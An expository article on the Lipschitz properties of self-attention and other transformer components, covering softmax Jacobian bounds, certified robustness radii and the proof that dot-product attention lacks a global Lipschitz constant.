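# Lipschitz properties of self-attention and transformer components

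## What a Lipschitz constant measures and what a transformer block computes

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, moving an input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input starts. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), he wrote down the defining inequality in 1864 while studying Fourier series and later used it to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

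A neural network's Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive its output is to changes in its input, so a small, known constant guarantees that a slight disturbance of the input changes the output only slightly. Most early work on such guarantees concerned fully connected and convolutional networks. Transformers, the basis of today's large language models, instead rely on self-attention, an operation in which each element of a sequence draws information from the others. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the usual form of this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. Much of the research since then has studied which bounds hold on restricted inputs, and the drawbacks of redesigning or retraining a transformer to satisfy a bound.

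### The same function, three answers

A function f has Lipschitz bound L on a set of inputs if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every x and y in the set,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep the words "bound" and "constant" apart, and it pays to do so, because a proven bound may lie far above the true constant. A function with L = 1 never enlarges a distance; the usual terms are 1-Lipschitz and non-expansive.

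A function's Lipschitz constant depends on which inputs the inequality has to cover. The slope of f(x) = x² is 2x, which grows without limit, so no L works over all real numbers. Between −R and R, the constant is 2R. At a single point x, the function stretches very small steps by a factor of 2|x|, which is its local Lipschitz constant there. Dot-product attention likewise has no global constant. It has a finite constant when the inputs are limited in size, and its local constant at any of those inputs is no larger.

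Some functions are not Lipschitz even when their inputs are bounded. Kim and colleagues give the example of √|x|, which is not Lipschitz on any interval around 0 because its slope becomes infinite there. The derivative must also stay bounded over the input range.

### Jacobians, and why constants multiply

With many inputs and outputs the slope becomes a matrix. The Jacobian J(x) holds the partial derivative of every output with respect to every input, and for a small step δ

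f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

How much J(x) stretches δ depends on the direction of δ. The spectral norm ‖J(x)‖₂ is the largest factor by which J(x) stretches any direction, and it equals the largest singular value of J(x). A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 triples a step along the first axis and halves one along the second, so its spectral norm is 3. For a differentiable function, the local Lipschitz constant at x is ‖J(x)‖₂.

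On an open convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian norm. It cannot be smaller because, if the Jacobian at some point stretches a direction by a factor of 3, a short enough step from that point in that direction changes the output by almost three times the step's length. It cannot be larger because the segment from x to y can be split into small pieces, each of which changes the output by at most the supremum times its length, and these lengths add up to ‖x − y‖. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses this argument to bound the Lipschitz constant of a small transformer.

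The equality can fail on a set that is not convex. For example, a function on a horseshoe-shaped region can rise gently along it from one tip to the other. Its slope is small everywhere, but its values at the tips are very different even though the tips are close together. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) states the equality for any open connected set, which is slightly too general. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes the convexity condition. The error doesn't affect the attention results, because the sets they use are balls or products of balls, which are convex.

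A network applies its layers one after another, and the Lipschitz bounds of composed functions multiply. If f stretches distances by at most L₁ and g by at most L₂, then g applied after f stretches them by at most L₁L₂. The chain rule gives the same bound, because the Jacobian of the composition is the product of the two Jacobians, and the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. If the network instead adds the outputs of f and g, the bounds add to give L₁ + L₂.

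The product is only an upper bound, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product rule gives 100. Computing the exact constant would avoid this overestimate, but Kim and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, so no known method stays practical as the network grows.

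### From a constant to a guarantee

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which a model gets wrong. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after an attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early study of adversarial examples, connected them to Lipschitz bounds. It stressed that a small bound rules out adversarial examples within some distance, although a large bound does not prove that they exist.

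To find that distance, suppose a classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, and that the winner leads the runner-up by a gap m. If the input moves by ε, the vector of scores moves by at most Lε in Euclidean length. The cheapest way to erase the lead is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the second by m/2, which takes a movement of length m/√2. So the answer cannot change as long as ε stays below

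certified radius = m / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gave an early statement of this rule. With a gap of 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.14. This is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size changes each of the 150,528 values by less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255 if it is spread evenly, or changes a single value by 36 steps if it is concentrated there.

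The √2 is specific to Euclidean distance. If we measure both inputs and scores by their largest single coordinate, each of the two scores can move by the full Lε, and the divisor becomes 2L. L also has little meaning without the gap. Dividing every score by 10 turns a 10-Lipschitz classifier into a 1-Lipschitz one but leaves every radius unchanged, since the gap shrinks by the same factor. The guarantee covers only stability, and as Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

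Any proven bound can replace L in the radius formula, but an overestimate shrinks the radius in proportion. On a small, ordinarily trained image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find. Their search may have missed the steepest point, so the true ratio could be lower. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that such layer-by-layer products grow exponentially with depth, so it uses local constants instead. The radius formula still holds with a local constant, provided the perturbation stays inside the region where that constant is valid, as *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) explains. A constant valid only within distance 0.05 of an input can certify a radius of at most 0.05, even if the formula gives a larger one.

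Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the global Lipschitz constant of the classifier they measured was only 1.13 times the local one, so using the local constant would have gained little. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so obtaining a bound requires restricting the inputs or changing the design. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

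### One attention head

A transformer receives a sequence of n tokens, each a vector of d numbers that represents a word piece or an image patch. The tokens are the rows of an n × d matrix X. An attention head of width k has three learned d × k weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and V, and computes the following:

| Step | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | XW_Q | n × k |
| Keys | XW_K | n × k |
| Values | XV | n × k |
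| Scores | (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ / √k | n × n |
| Attention weights | P = softmax of each row of the scores | n × n |
| Output | PXV | n × k |

The score in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √k. Softmax exponentiates the scores in row i and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. These weights form row i of P, and row i of the output is the average of the tokens' values under these weights. The division by √k comes from the original 2017 transformer paper. It keeps the scores moderate, because dot products of random vectors grow in proportion to √k.

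Queries and keys only ever appear multiplied together, so it is convenient to merge their weights into one d × d matrix, A = W_QW_Kᵀ/√k. The whole head is then

softmax(XAXᵀ) · XV.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. Castin and colleagues write the transpose of A, which has the same spectral norm. Here V always means the weights that produce the values, although many texts use it for the matrix of values itself.

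For example, suppose d = 1, the two tokens are 1 and 2, and A = V = 1. The first token has scores 1 and 2, which give weights 0.27 and 0.73, so its output is 0.27 · 1 + 0.73 · 2 = 1.73. The second has scores 2 and 4, weights 0.12 and 0.88, and output 1.88. Changing a token changes both the values being averaged and the weights, and the Jacobian that Yudin and colleagues work with is a sum of two terms, one for each effect. If the weights were fixed, the head would be a linear map. But the scores are products of tokens, so multiplying both tokens by 10 multiplies every score by 100.

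In practice a layer runs several heads in parallel, usually with k equal to d divided by the number of heads. It joins their outputs into an n × d matrix and multiplies that by another learned matrix. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### The block around it

A transformer block wraps the attention layer in three other components. In the arrangement that is now more common, the block computes

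Y = X + Attention(Norm(X))
Z = Y + FeedForward(Norm(Y)).

The terms "X +" and "Y +" are residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, with two matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear function, the activation, between them. Norm also acts on one token at a time, and comes in two main versions:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + β
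RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ √d · x / ‖x‖.

Here γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the token's d entries. Implementations usually add a small positive ε inside the square root in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The placement of normalization above is called pre-LN. The original transformer used post-LN, which normalizes after the addition: Norm(X + Attention(X)).

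Under either placement, tokens pass through a normalization layer before they reach attention. Castin and colleagues point out that every token therefore has Euclidean length at most R, the token radius, which depends only on γ and β. If all entries of γ are 1, β is zero and d = 768, then R is √768, or about 27.7. Attention has no Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs, but inside a normalized transformer its inputs are bounded. A radius of 27.7 still allows very large scores.

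### Two ways to measure a change in a sequence

A Lipschitz constant compares two distances, and the distance between sequences can reasonably be measured in more than one way. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, treated as a single vector of n × d numbers. The max-token norm is the Euclidean length of the largest change to any one token. If the first of two tokens moves by 3 and the second by 4, the change is √(9 + 16) = 5 in the Frobenius norm and 4 in the max-token norm.

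The choice of norm can change the Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of tokens. Suppose there are two tokens, both put all their attention weight on the first, and V is the identity, so the head maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁). If x₁ moves by 1 and the weights stay fixed, the input changes by 1 in either norm. The output changes by √2 in the Frobenius norm, because the change appears twice, and by 1 in the max-token norm. With n tokens these factors become √n and 1, so this head's sensitivity grows with sequence length only in the Frobenius norm. The max-token constant can also be the larger of the two. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, 0) has constant √2 in the Frobenius norm and 2 in the max-token norm.

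Castin and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, as does *ROAD*. This norm suits an attacker with one budget for the whole input. Newhouse and colleagues build on the attention design of *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), and both works use the max-token norm, which suits an attacker who may alter every token a little. Both also divide each token's length by √d, a factor that cancels out when input and output tokens have the same width. Bounds in the Frobenius and max-token norms must be converted before they can be compared, and the conversion can loosen a bound by a factor of up to √n.

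### The easy parts and the hard parts

Most parts of the block have Lipschitz constants that are easy to bound. A linear layer Wx + b has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖₂, since b cancels when one subtracts two outputs. Luo and colleagues list the constants of common activations as 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. By the product rule, a feed-forward layer with GELU has a constant of at most 1.13 times the product of the spectral norms of its two matrices. This bound holds in either sequence norm because the layer handles each token separately. The square of ReLU is one exception, because its slope grows without limit. Newhouse and colleagues started from a training recipe that used it, and they replaced it with GELU divided by 1.1289, GELU's maximum slope.

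The remaining components are softmax attention and normalization. Attention multiplies the values by weights that depend on the tokens, whereas a linear layer's weights are fixed. Normalization divides each token by a measure of its own size or spread, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

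## How softmax weights respond to changes in their scores

Softmax acts on each row of attention scores separately, so it is enough to study one row. If the scores in that row are z₁, …, zₙ, the weights are

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Raising z_i increases the numerator of p_i and the denominator that all the weights share. Differentiating gives

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i), and ∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j for j ≠ i.

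In matrix form, the Jacobian is J = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For two tokens with weights 0.27 and 0.73, the diagonal entries of J are about 0.20 and the off-diagonal entries are about −0.20. Raising the second score by 0.1 therefore moves about 0.02 of the weight from the first token to the second.

J is also a covariance matrix. If the scores change by small amounts v₁, …, vₙ, then p_i changes by about p_i(v_i − v̄), where v̄ is the average of the changes, weighted by p. A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average, and adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. If we draw a token at random, choosing token i with probability p_i, the variance of its score change is exactly vᵀJv.

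### Why the constant is 1/2

J is symmetric and, because variances are never negative, has no negative eigenvalues. Its spectral norm is therefore the largest variance that the entries of a unit vector v can have. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, bounds this variance using two facts. Numbers in an interval of width w have variance at most w²/4, and two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2. The variance is therefore at most (√2)²/4 = 1/2. Weights of (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0) reach this value when one of the two leading scores rises and the other falls by the same amount.

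Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. Nair (2025) points out in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that, with three or more tokens, the local constant therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 without reaching it, though the global constant is still 1/2.

Nair also proved that the Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every q-norm, (Σ|x_i|^q)^(1/q) with q ≥ 1, as long as the same norm is used for scores and weights. The absolute values in row i of J add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2. The largest of these row sums is the norm of J when scores and weights are both measured by their largest absolute coordinate (q = ∞). J is symmetric, so its column sums are the same, and the largest is the norm for q = 1. A standard interpolation inequality then extends the bound to every q in between.

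Wang calls the Lipschitz constant 1/2 classical, but Nair lists nine papers from 2017 to 2024 that used 1. The guarantees in those papers are valid but weaker than necessary. The difference matters in the systems Wang studies, where the weights feed back into their own scores, as when an option's popularity makes it more attractive. With the constant 1, a standard argument proves that such a system settles into a single outcome if the feedback strength is below 1. With 1/2, the same argument works for any strength below 2. In the simplest model with two options, additional outcomes appear as soon as the strength exceeds 2.

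A constant that is too small does more harm, because it can be used to certify something false. Nair found the value 1/4 in a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues, and *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) gives the same value. This value is too small, because for two equal weights every entry of J is 1/4 or −1/4, but the spectral norm is 1/2.

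Trained models can come close to the worst case. Nair took attention scores from two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, on 100 prompts from each of two test sets, added small random changes and recorded the largest ratio of weight change to score change. On one test set, the largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. By the row-sum formula, ratios this high require a row in which one token has very close to half the weight. Because these figures are maxima over many rows, they don't show how common such rows are.

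### Temperature

Many texts write softmax with a temperature τ, which divides the scores before exponentiation. By the chain rule, the Jacobian becomes (diag(p) − ppᵀ)/τ and the Lipschitz constant becomes 1/(2τ). Attention divides the dot products of queries and keys by √k, where k is the head width, so its temperature is √k. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the bound 1/(2√k) for changes measured by their largest coordinate. With a head width of 64, the largest change in any weight is at most 1/16 of the largest change in any dot product. Training can offset the division by √k by making the query and key matrices larger.

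Lowering the temperature also changes the weights themselves, which can make them less sensitive to changes in the scores. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and one score rises by 0.01 while the other falls by 0.01. At τ = 1, the weights move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.505 and 0.495. At τ = 0.01, they move to 0.88 and 0.12. If the scores had started a full point apart, the same change at τ = 0.01 would have had no visible effect, because the leading token would have held practically all the weight either way. A low temperature makes softmax very sensitive near ties and insensitive away from them. Mudarisov and colleagues found that sensitivity in GPT-2 grew in proportion to 1/τ at low temperatures. The rest of this section uses scores that already include the division by √k, so τ = 1 unless a formula shows it.

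### A bound from the two largest weights

The constant 1/2 describes the worst possible weights, and most rows are far from it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest weights in a row. Yudin and colleagues proved that

‖J‖₂ ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

This bound is 1/n for uniform weights over n tokens, 0 for one-hot weights, where a single token has weight 1, and 1/2 for weights of one half on each of two tokens. All three values are exact. The bound is also exact whenever the tokens after the first share the remaining weight equally. For example, with one weight of 0.5 and five of 0.1, it equals the true norm, 0.3, whereas the row-sum formula gives 0.5. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is slightly too high, at 0.40 against a true norm of 0.39.

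The proof starts from eigenvalue interlacing, a standard result. The eigenvalues of diag(p) are the weights, and subtracting the rank-one matrix ppᵀ can lower each eigenvalue only as far as the next one down. The largest eigenvalue λ of J therefore lies between p₂ and p₁. This bounds the norm by p₁, but the bound is loose for a nearly one-hot row, where p₁ is close to 1 and the norm is close to 0.

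To improve on this, let y be an eigenvector for λ, with its sign chosen so that m = Σ p_j y_j is not negative. Then (p_i − λ)y_i = m p_i for every i. Since p₁ ≥ λ ≥ p₂, the first entry of y is positive and the others are zero or negative, apart from ties, which need separate treatment. The change that moves the weights most therefore raises the top score and lowers the rest. The entries of y sum to zero because the columns of J do. If y is scaled so that y₁ = 1, the other entries sum to −1 and reduce m by at most p₂, so m is at least p₁ − p₂. Setting i = 1 in the eigenvalue equation gives λ = p₁(1 − m), which is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

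Yudin and colleagues compared three bounds with the exact norm on attention rows from ViT-L, a large vision transformer. Their own bound was too high by 3.5% on average, the row-sum bound by 85%, and p₁ alone by about 2,000%.

The norm can be small either when a row spreads its attention thinly or when it puts nearly all of it on one token, so both kinds of row are about equally stable by the Euclidean measure. The norm is at least p₁(1 − p₁), the diagonal entry of J for the top token, so a norm below 0.09 means that the largest weight is either under 0.1 or over 0.9. Yudin and colleagues use their bound as a training penalty, JaSMin, which pushes rows toward one of these extremes.

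### How much weight moves in total

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures the same Jacobian differently. The size of a score change is the largest change to any single score, and the size of the response is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, describe this pair of norms as the natural one when the outputs are probabilities. They also state the classical worst case, which is that the summed change in the weights never exceeds the largest change in a score. Emadi found the exact local value for any weights p and temperature τ:

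‖J‖ = θ(p)/τ, with θ(p) = 4 · max p(S)(1 − p(S)).

The maximum is over all groups S of tokens, and p(S) is the total weight of the group.

The formula follows from the covariance picture. The summed response is a convex function of the score changes, so a worst case has every score moving by the full amount, either up or down. Let S be the group of tokens whose scores rise by 1 while all others fall by 1, and let p(S) be the group's total weight. The weighted average score change is 2p(S) − 1. The weight of each token i in S rises by p_i times the difference between 1 and this average, or 2p_i(1 − p(S)). The weights in S rise by a total of 2p(S)(1 − p(S)) and the other weights fall by the same total, so the absolute changes sum to 4p(S)(1 − p(S)).

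θ reaches its maximum of 1 when some group of tokens has exactly half the weight. The sum counts moved weight twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the share of weight that moves is θ/2 per unit of score change.

For uniform weights over an even number n of tokens, θ is 1 and the spectral norm is 1/n. If 1,000 tokens each have weight 0.001, raising half of the scores by 0.01 and lowering the other half by 0.01 changes each weight by about 1%, or 0.00001.

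In Euclidean length, the scores move by 0.01 · √1000 = 0.316 and the weights by 0.000316, a ratio of 0.001. In Emadi's norms, the scores move by 0.01 and the weights by 1,000 · 0.00001 = 0.01, a ratio of 1. The same event gives different ratios because a change to all 1,000 scores is large in Euclidean length, while 1,000 tiny changes in the weights are small.

Both measures of the weight change give the same result for the head's output, provided each is paired with a matching measure of the values. Suppose the value is 1 for the tokens whose scores rose and −1 for the others. The head's output then moves from 0 to 0.01. Emadi's method multiplies the summed weight change, 0.01, by the largest absolute value, 1. The Euclidean method multiplies 0.000316 by the Euclidean length of the list of values, √1000, and also gets 0.01. Omitting the factor √1000 would make the Euclidean result too small.

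*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses a third measure, the trace of J, on the grounds that a "large" Jacobian has no single definition. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and for softmax it equals 1 − Σp_i². The three measures rank the same rows differently:

| Weights in the row | Spectral norm | Trace | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on each of 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |
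| 0.5 on one token, 0.001 on each of 500 others | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 on another | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 1 on one token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They agree only that a one-hot row is insensitive.

### Attention that concentrates during training

Attention usually starts out close to uniform and becomes more concentrated as a model learns. Emadi tested whether the weights also become less sensitive to changes in their scores, using three training runs of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2-style model. The runs differed only in their random seeds. Emadi sampled 512 attention rows at a time from the first, middle and last layers.

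Finding θ exactly means finding the group of tokens whose total weight is closest to one half, which is impractical for rows of up to 1,024 tokens. Emadi instead added up the weights from largest to smallest and used the running total closest to one half, which gives a lower bound on θ. For weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound is 0.96, but the true value is 1 because 0.4 and 0.1 add up to one half.

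Attention became more concentrated, with normalized entropy (1 for uniform weights, 0 for one-hot weights) falling from 0.987 to 0.726 and the average largest weight in a row rising from 0.010 to 0.174. Yet the median lower bound on θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer at every checkpoint.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this result. Adding tokens to a group one at a time raises the group's weight by at most p₁ per step, so some group has a weight within p₁/2 of one half, and therefore θ ≥ 1 − p₁². A row whose largest weight is 0.174 must have θ of at least 0.97, however the other weights are distributed. When one token holds more than half the weight, θ is exactly 4p₁(1 − p₁), which drops below 0.5 only when that token holds more than about 85%.

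In the middle layer, the most concentrated 5% of rows had lower bounds of at most 0.26 to 0.58, depending on the run, and the largest weights in these rows approached 0.9.

Moderate concentration makes a row more sensitive by the Euclidean measure. If a row's largest weight is 0.010, its softmax Jacobian has a spectral norm of at most 0.010. If the largest weight is 0.174, the norm is at least 0.144. These weights are averages from Emadi, who did not report spectral norms, but for rows with these values the norm would increase more than tenfold.

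The runs covered only the first 2,000 updates, so they do not show how concentrated attention becomes in a fully trained model. A high θ also does not indicate healthy training, because in two further runs with post-LN, learning stalled while attention was still almost uniform, and the median bound was also close to 1.

Concentration therefore reduces sensitivity reliably only when one token takes nearly all the weight, and even then only near the current scores. With two tokens scoring 10 and 0, the spectral norm is about 0.0001. If the first score falls by 5 and the second rises by 5, the scores are equal and the norm is 1/2. Softmax does not limit changes in its input scores. In attention, these scores are products of tokens, so when the tokens have large norms, a small change to one of them can move a score by much more than 5.

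## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant when its tokens can be of any size. Whatever number L one picks, there are two sequences of the same length whose outputs are more than L times as far apart as the sequences themselves. The result holds at any fixed length of two or more tokens, provided that V and the merged query-key matrix A are both nonzero. If A were zero, every score would be zero and the head would simply average the values, which is a linear operation. (Kim and colleagues only require the query and key matrices to be nonzero separately. That is slightly too weak, because two nonzero matrices can have a zero product.)

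### The proof for one-dimensional tokens

Suppose each token is a single number and V = 1. The matrix A is then a single number a, and the output for token i is

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij proportional to exp(a x_i x_j).

A small change in x_i affects f_i in two ways. First, x_i is one of the numbers in the average, with weight P_ii, which contributes P_ii to the derivative. Second, the change alters the scores and therefore the weights. If the scores in row i change by small amounts v_j with weighted average v̄, the resulting change in the output is, to first order, Σ_j P_ij(v_j − v̄)x_j, which is the covariance of the score changes and the tokens under the attention weights.

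The score a x_i x_j changes at the rate a x_j, and the covariance of a x_j with x_j is a times the variance of the tokens. Token i's score with itself, a x_i², changes twice as fast, which adds one more term. Altogether,

∂f_i/∂x_i = a · Var_i + a P_ii x_i(x_i − f_i) + P_ii,

where Var_i is the variance of the tokens under the weights in row i.

When x_i = 0, every score in row i is zero, whatever the other tokens are, so every weight is 1/n. The middle term vanishes and the derivative becomes a · Var_i + 1/n, where Var_i is now the ordinary variance of the n tokens. Spreading out the other tokens makes this variance arbitrarily large. This entry of the Jacobian therefore grows without limit if a is positive and falls without limit if a is negative, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

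The proof depends on the weights staying uniform while the tokens move apart. For most other values of x_i, spreading the tokens out also spreads out their scores. One token then receives nearly all the weight, and the variance under the weights shrinks toward zero.

### Three tokens

Let the tokens be 0, s and −s, with a = 1. The zero token gives each of the three a weight of 1/3, so its output is 0. The variance is 2s²/3 and the derivative is

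2s²/3 + 1/3,

which equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

Suppose s = 100 and the zero token moves to 0.01. Its scores with the two distant tokens change from 0 to 1 and −1, and its weights on 0.01, 100 and −100 change from 1/3 each to 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. Its output rises from 0 to 57.5. If the token moves to 0.05 instead, it puts more than 99% of its weight on the token at 100, and its output is 99.3.

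These numbers also give a proof without calculus. Moving the zero token by 1/s changes the two scores to 1 and −1 for any s, so for large s the output moves by about 0.575s. The ratio of output change to input change is then about 0.575s², which exceeds any proposed L once s is large enough.

The extreme sensitivity is confined to a narrow range. With s = 100, the derivative is 6,667 when the token is at 0, about 68 when it is at 0.05 and less than 0.5 when it is at 0.1. By then one token receives nearly all the attention weight, so a further small move barely changes the output. The other two tokens don't have this sensitivity. Each has a score of 10,000 with itself, so it copies its own value, and its output moves as far as it does.

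### Why a Lipschitz softmax is not enough

Nair's result that softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 remains true here. It limits how far the weights move when the scores move, but attention has a step before softmax and another after it, and neither has a limit of its own. The move from 0 to 0.01 breaks down as follows, with all changes in Euclidean length:

| Step | Change going in | Change coming out | Factor |
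|---|---|---|---|
| Token to scores | 0.01 | 1.41 | 141 |
| Scores to weights (softmax) | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Weights to output | 0.42 | 57.5 | 137 |

Softmax shrinks the change. The first factor is large because a score is the product of two tokens, so moving one changes the score in proportion to the size of the other. The last factor is large because the values being averaged are far apart. Both of these factors grow in proportion to s, so the derivative grows like s².

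Removing one of the two factors slows the growth but does not stop it. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes attention whose query is a learned parameter from transformer attention, where the query comes from the input, making the score quadratic. With a fixed query, the scores are linear in the tokens. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the tokens are (0, s) and (0, −s). Both scores are 0, and the output is the midpoint between the tokens. Moving the first token by a small ε along the first axis raises its score by ε and shifts a weight of ε/4 from the second token to the first. The output moves by εs/2 along the second axis, so the ratio still grows, but only linearly in s.

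### Two common errors

Limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices bounds the Lipschitz constant of a fully connected network with standard activations, but not that of attention. In the three-token example, every weight equals 1 and the derivative is still unbounded. Reducing a from 1 to 0.01 does not bound it either, because tokens ten times as far apart produce the same variance term.

*SpecFormer* (2024) trains vision transformers with a penalty on the largest singular values of their weight matrices, but does not treat this as a global guarantee. It argues that inputs are bounded in practice and that robustness to small perturbations requires only a local Lipschitz constant around each input. *LipsFormer* (2023) derives a global bound from bounded weights, but only after replacing the dot product with cosine similarity, which does not grow with the tokens' norms.

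The other error is to attribute the lack of a global Lipschitz constant partly to sequence length, when the cause is the unbounded input norm. The theorem concerns sequences of one fixed length, and two tokens are enough to prove it. For tokens 0 and s, the derivative is s²/4 + 1/2, which grows without limit as s increases. Luo and colleagues make this error when they write that attention is not globally Lipschitz because its Lipschitz bound grows with the sequence length and the input norm. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the same explanation in the same words.

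Lengthening the sequence increases the derivative only modestly in this construction. Castin and colleagues check the quadratic growth numerically with one token at 0 and the rest divided equally between s and −s. In this arrangement, with s = 10, the derivative is 67 for three tokens and 99.9 for 1,001. It can't exceed about 100, because numbers between −10 and 10 have a variance of at most 100. Increasing s from 10 to 100 multiplies the derivative by about 100 for both lengths.

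When every token stays within a fixed radius, Castin and colleagues give a finite bound that holds for sequences of every length, so unlimited length does not cause the failure on its own either. The same bound appears in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025). Luo and colleagues' reasoning also has a gap. A bound that grows without limit does not show that the true constant does, since the bound may be loose. Kim and colleagues avoid this gap by computing an entry of the Jacobian itself.

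### What does not restore a bound, and what does

Real attention layers have more parts than the one-dimensional example, but the usual additions leave the theorem intact.

When tokens are vectors, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, and its entries can again grow without limit at x_i = 0. This can also happen when no token is near zero. If A is the identity and the tokens are (5, 0), (5, s) and (5, −s), the first token has a score of 25 with all three, so its weights are uniform for every s, and the covariance grows with s. The 
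covariance can grow without limit because tokens that are far apart can have nearly equal scores.

Some models add a learned bias vector to every query and another to every key. Castin and colleagues note that the key bias has no effect, because it adds the same number to every score in a row. The query bias only changes the token value at which the derivative can grow without bound. Kim and colleagues choose the token so that its query, including the bias, is zero, which is always possible if the query matrix has full rank. In one dimension with a query bias of 2, that token is −2. With the other tokens at 100 and −100, the derivative is 6,668, almost the same as before.

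A multi-head layer sums linear transformations of its heads' outputs, and without biases, a zero token has uniform attention weights in every head. Kim and colleagues conclude that the whole layer is not Lipschitz either. Strictly, this also requires that the heads' contributions not cancel, as they would if two identical heads entered the sum with opposite signs. Such exact cancellation has probability zero for randomly drawn weight matrices, so it is not a practical way to make the layer Lipschitz.

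The theorem holds for every p-norm with p from 1 to ∞. Each of these norms of a matrix is at least as large as the absolute value of every entry, so one unbounded entry makes the norm unbounded. The same is true of the Frobenius and max-token norms.

A causal mask does not make the Lipschitz constant finite, because the zero token can come last, where it attends to all the others. Dividing the scores by √k only rescales a. A residual connection changes the Lipschitz constant by at most 1, so an infinite constant stays infinite.

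Dot-product attention is Lipschitz on any closed and bounded set of inputs, for example when every coordinate of every token lies between 0 and 1, because it is continuously differentiable. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) states this result for sequences of fixed length. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests using the diameter of the set of allowed tokens to control how sensitive attention can be. In ordinary transformers, normalization already keeps the tokens that enter attention within a bounded set.

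Kim and colleagues considered restricting inputs to a bounded set and saw two difficulties. First, the constant may exist but be too large to be useful. If tokens may lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the three-token example shows that the constant is at least 67. Second, each layer receives its inputs from the layers before it, so the bounded set differs from layer to layer and depends on the learned weights. Passing every layer's inputs through a sigmoid would fix the set in advance, but gradients can vanish where the sigmoid is flat. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with a distance between tokens, which gives a bound over all inputs when queries and keys share the same weights.

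### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to a single attention layer whose inputs can be chosen freely, and it does not show how to attack a trained model. An attacker who edits an image's pixels or a text's words controls the tokens in later layers only indirectly, and normalization usually prevents one token from being at zero while the others are 100 away.

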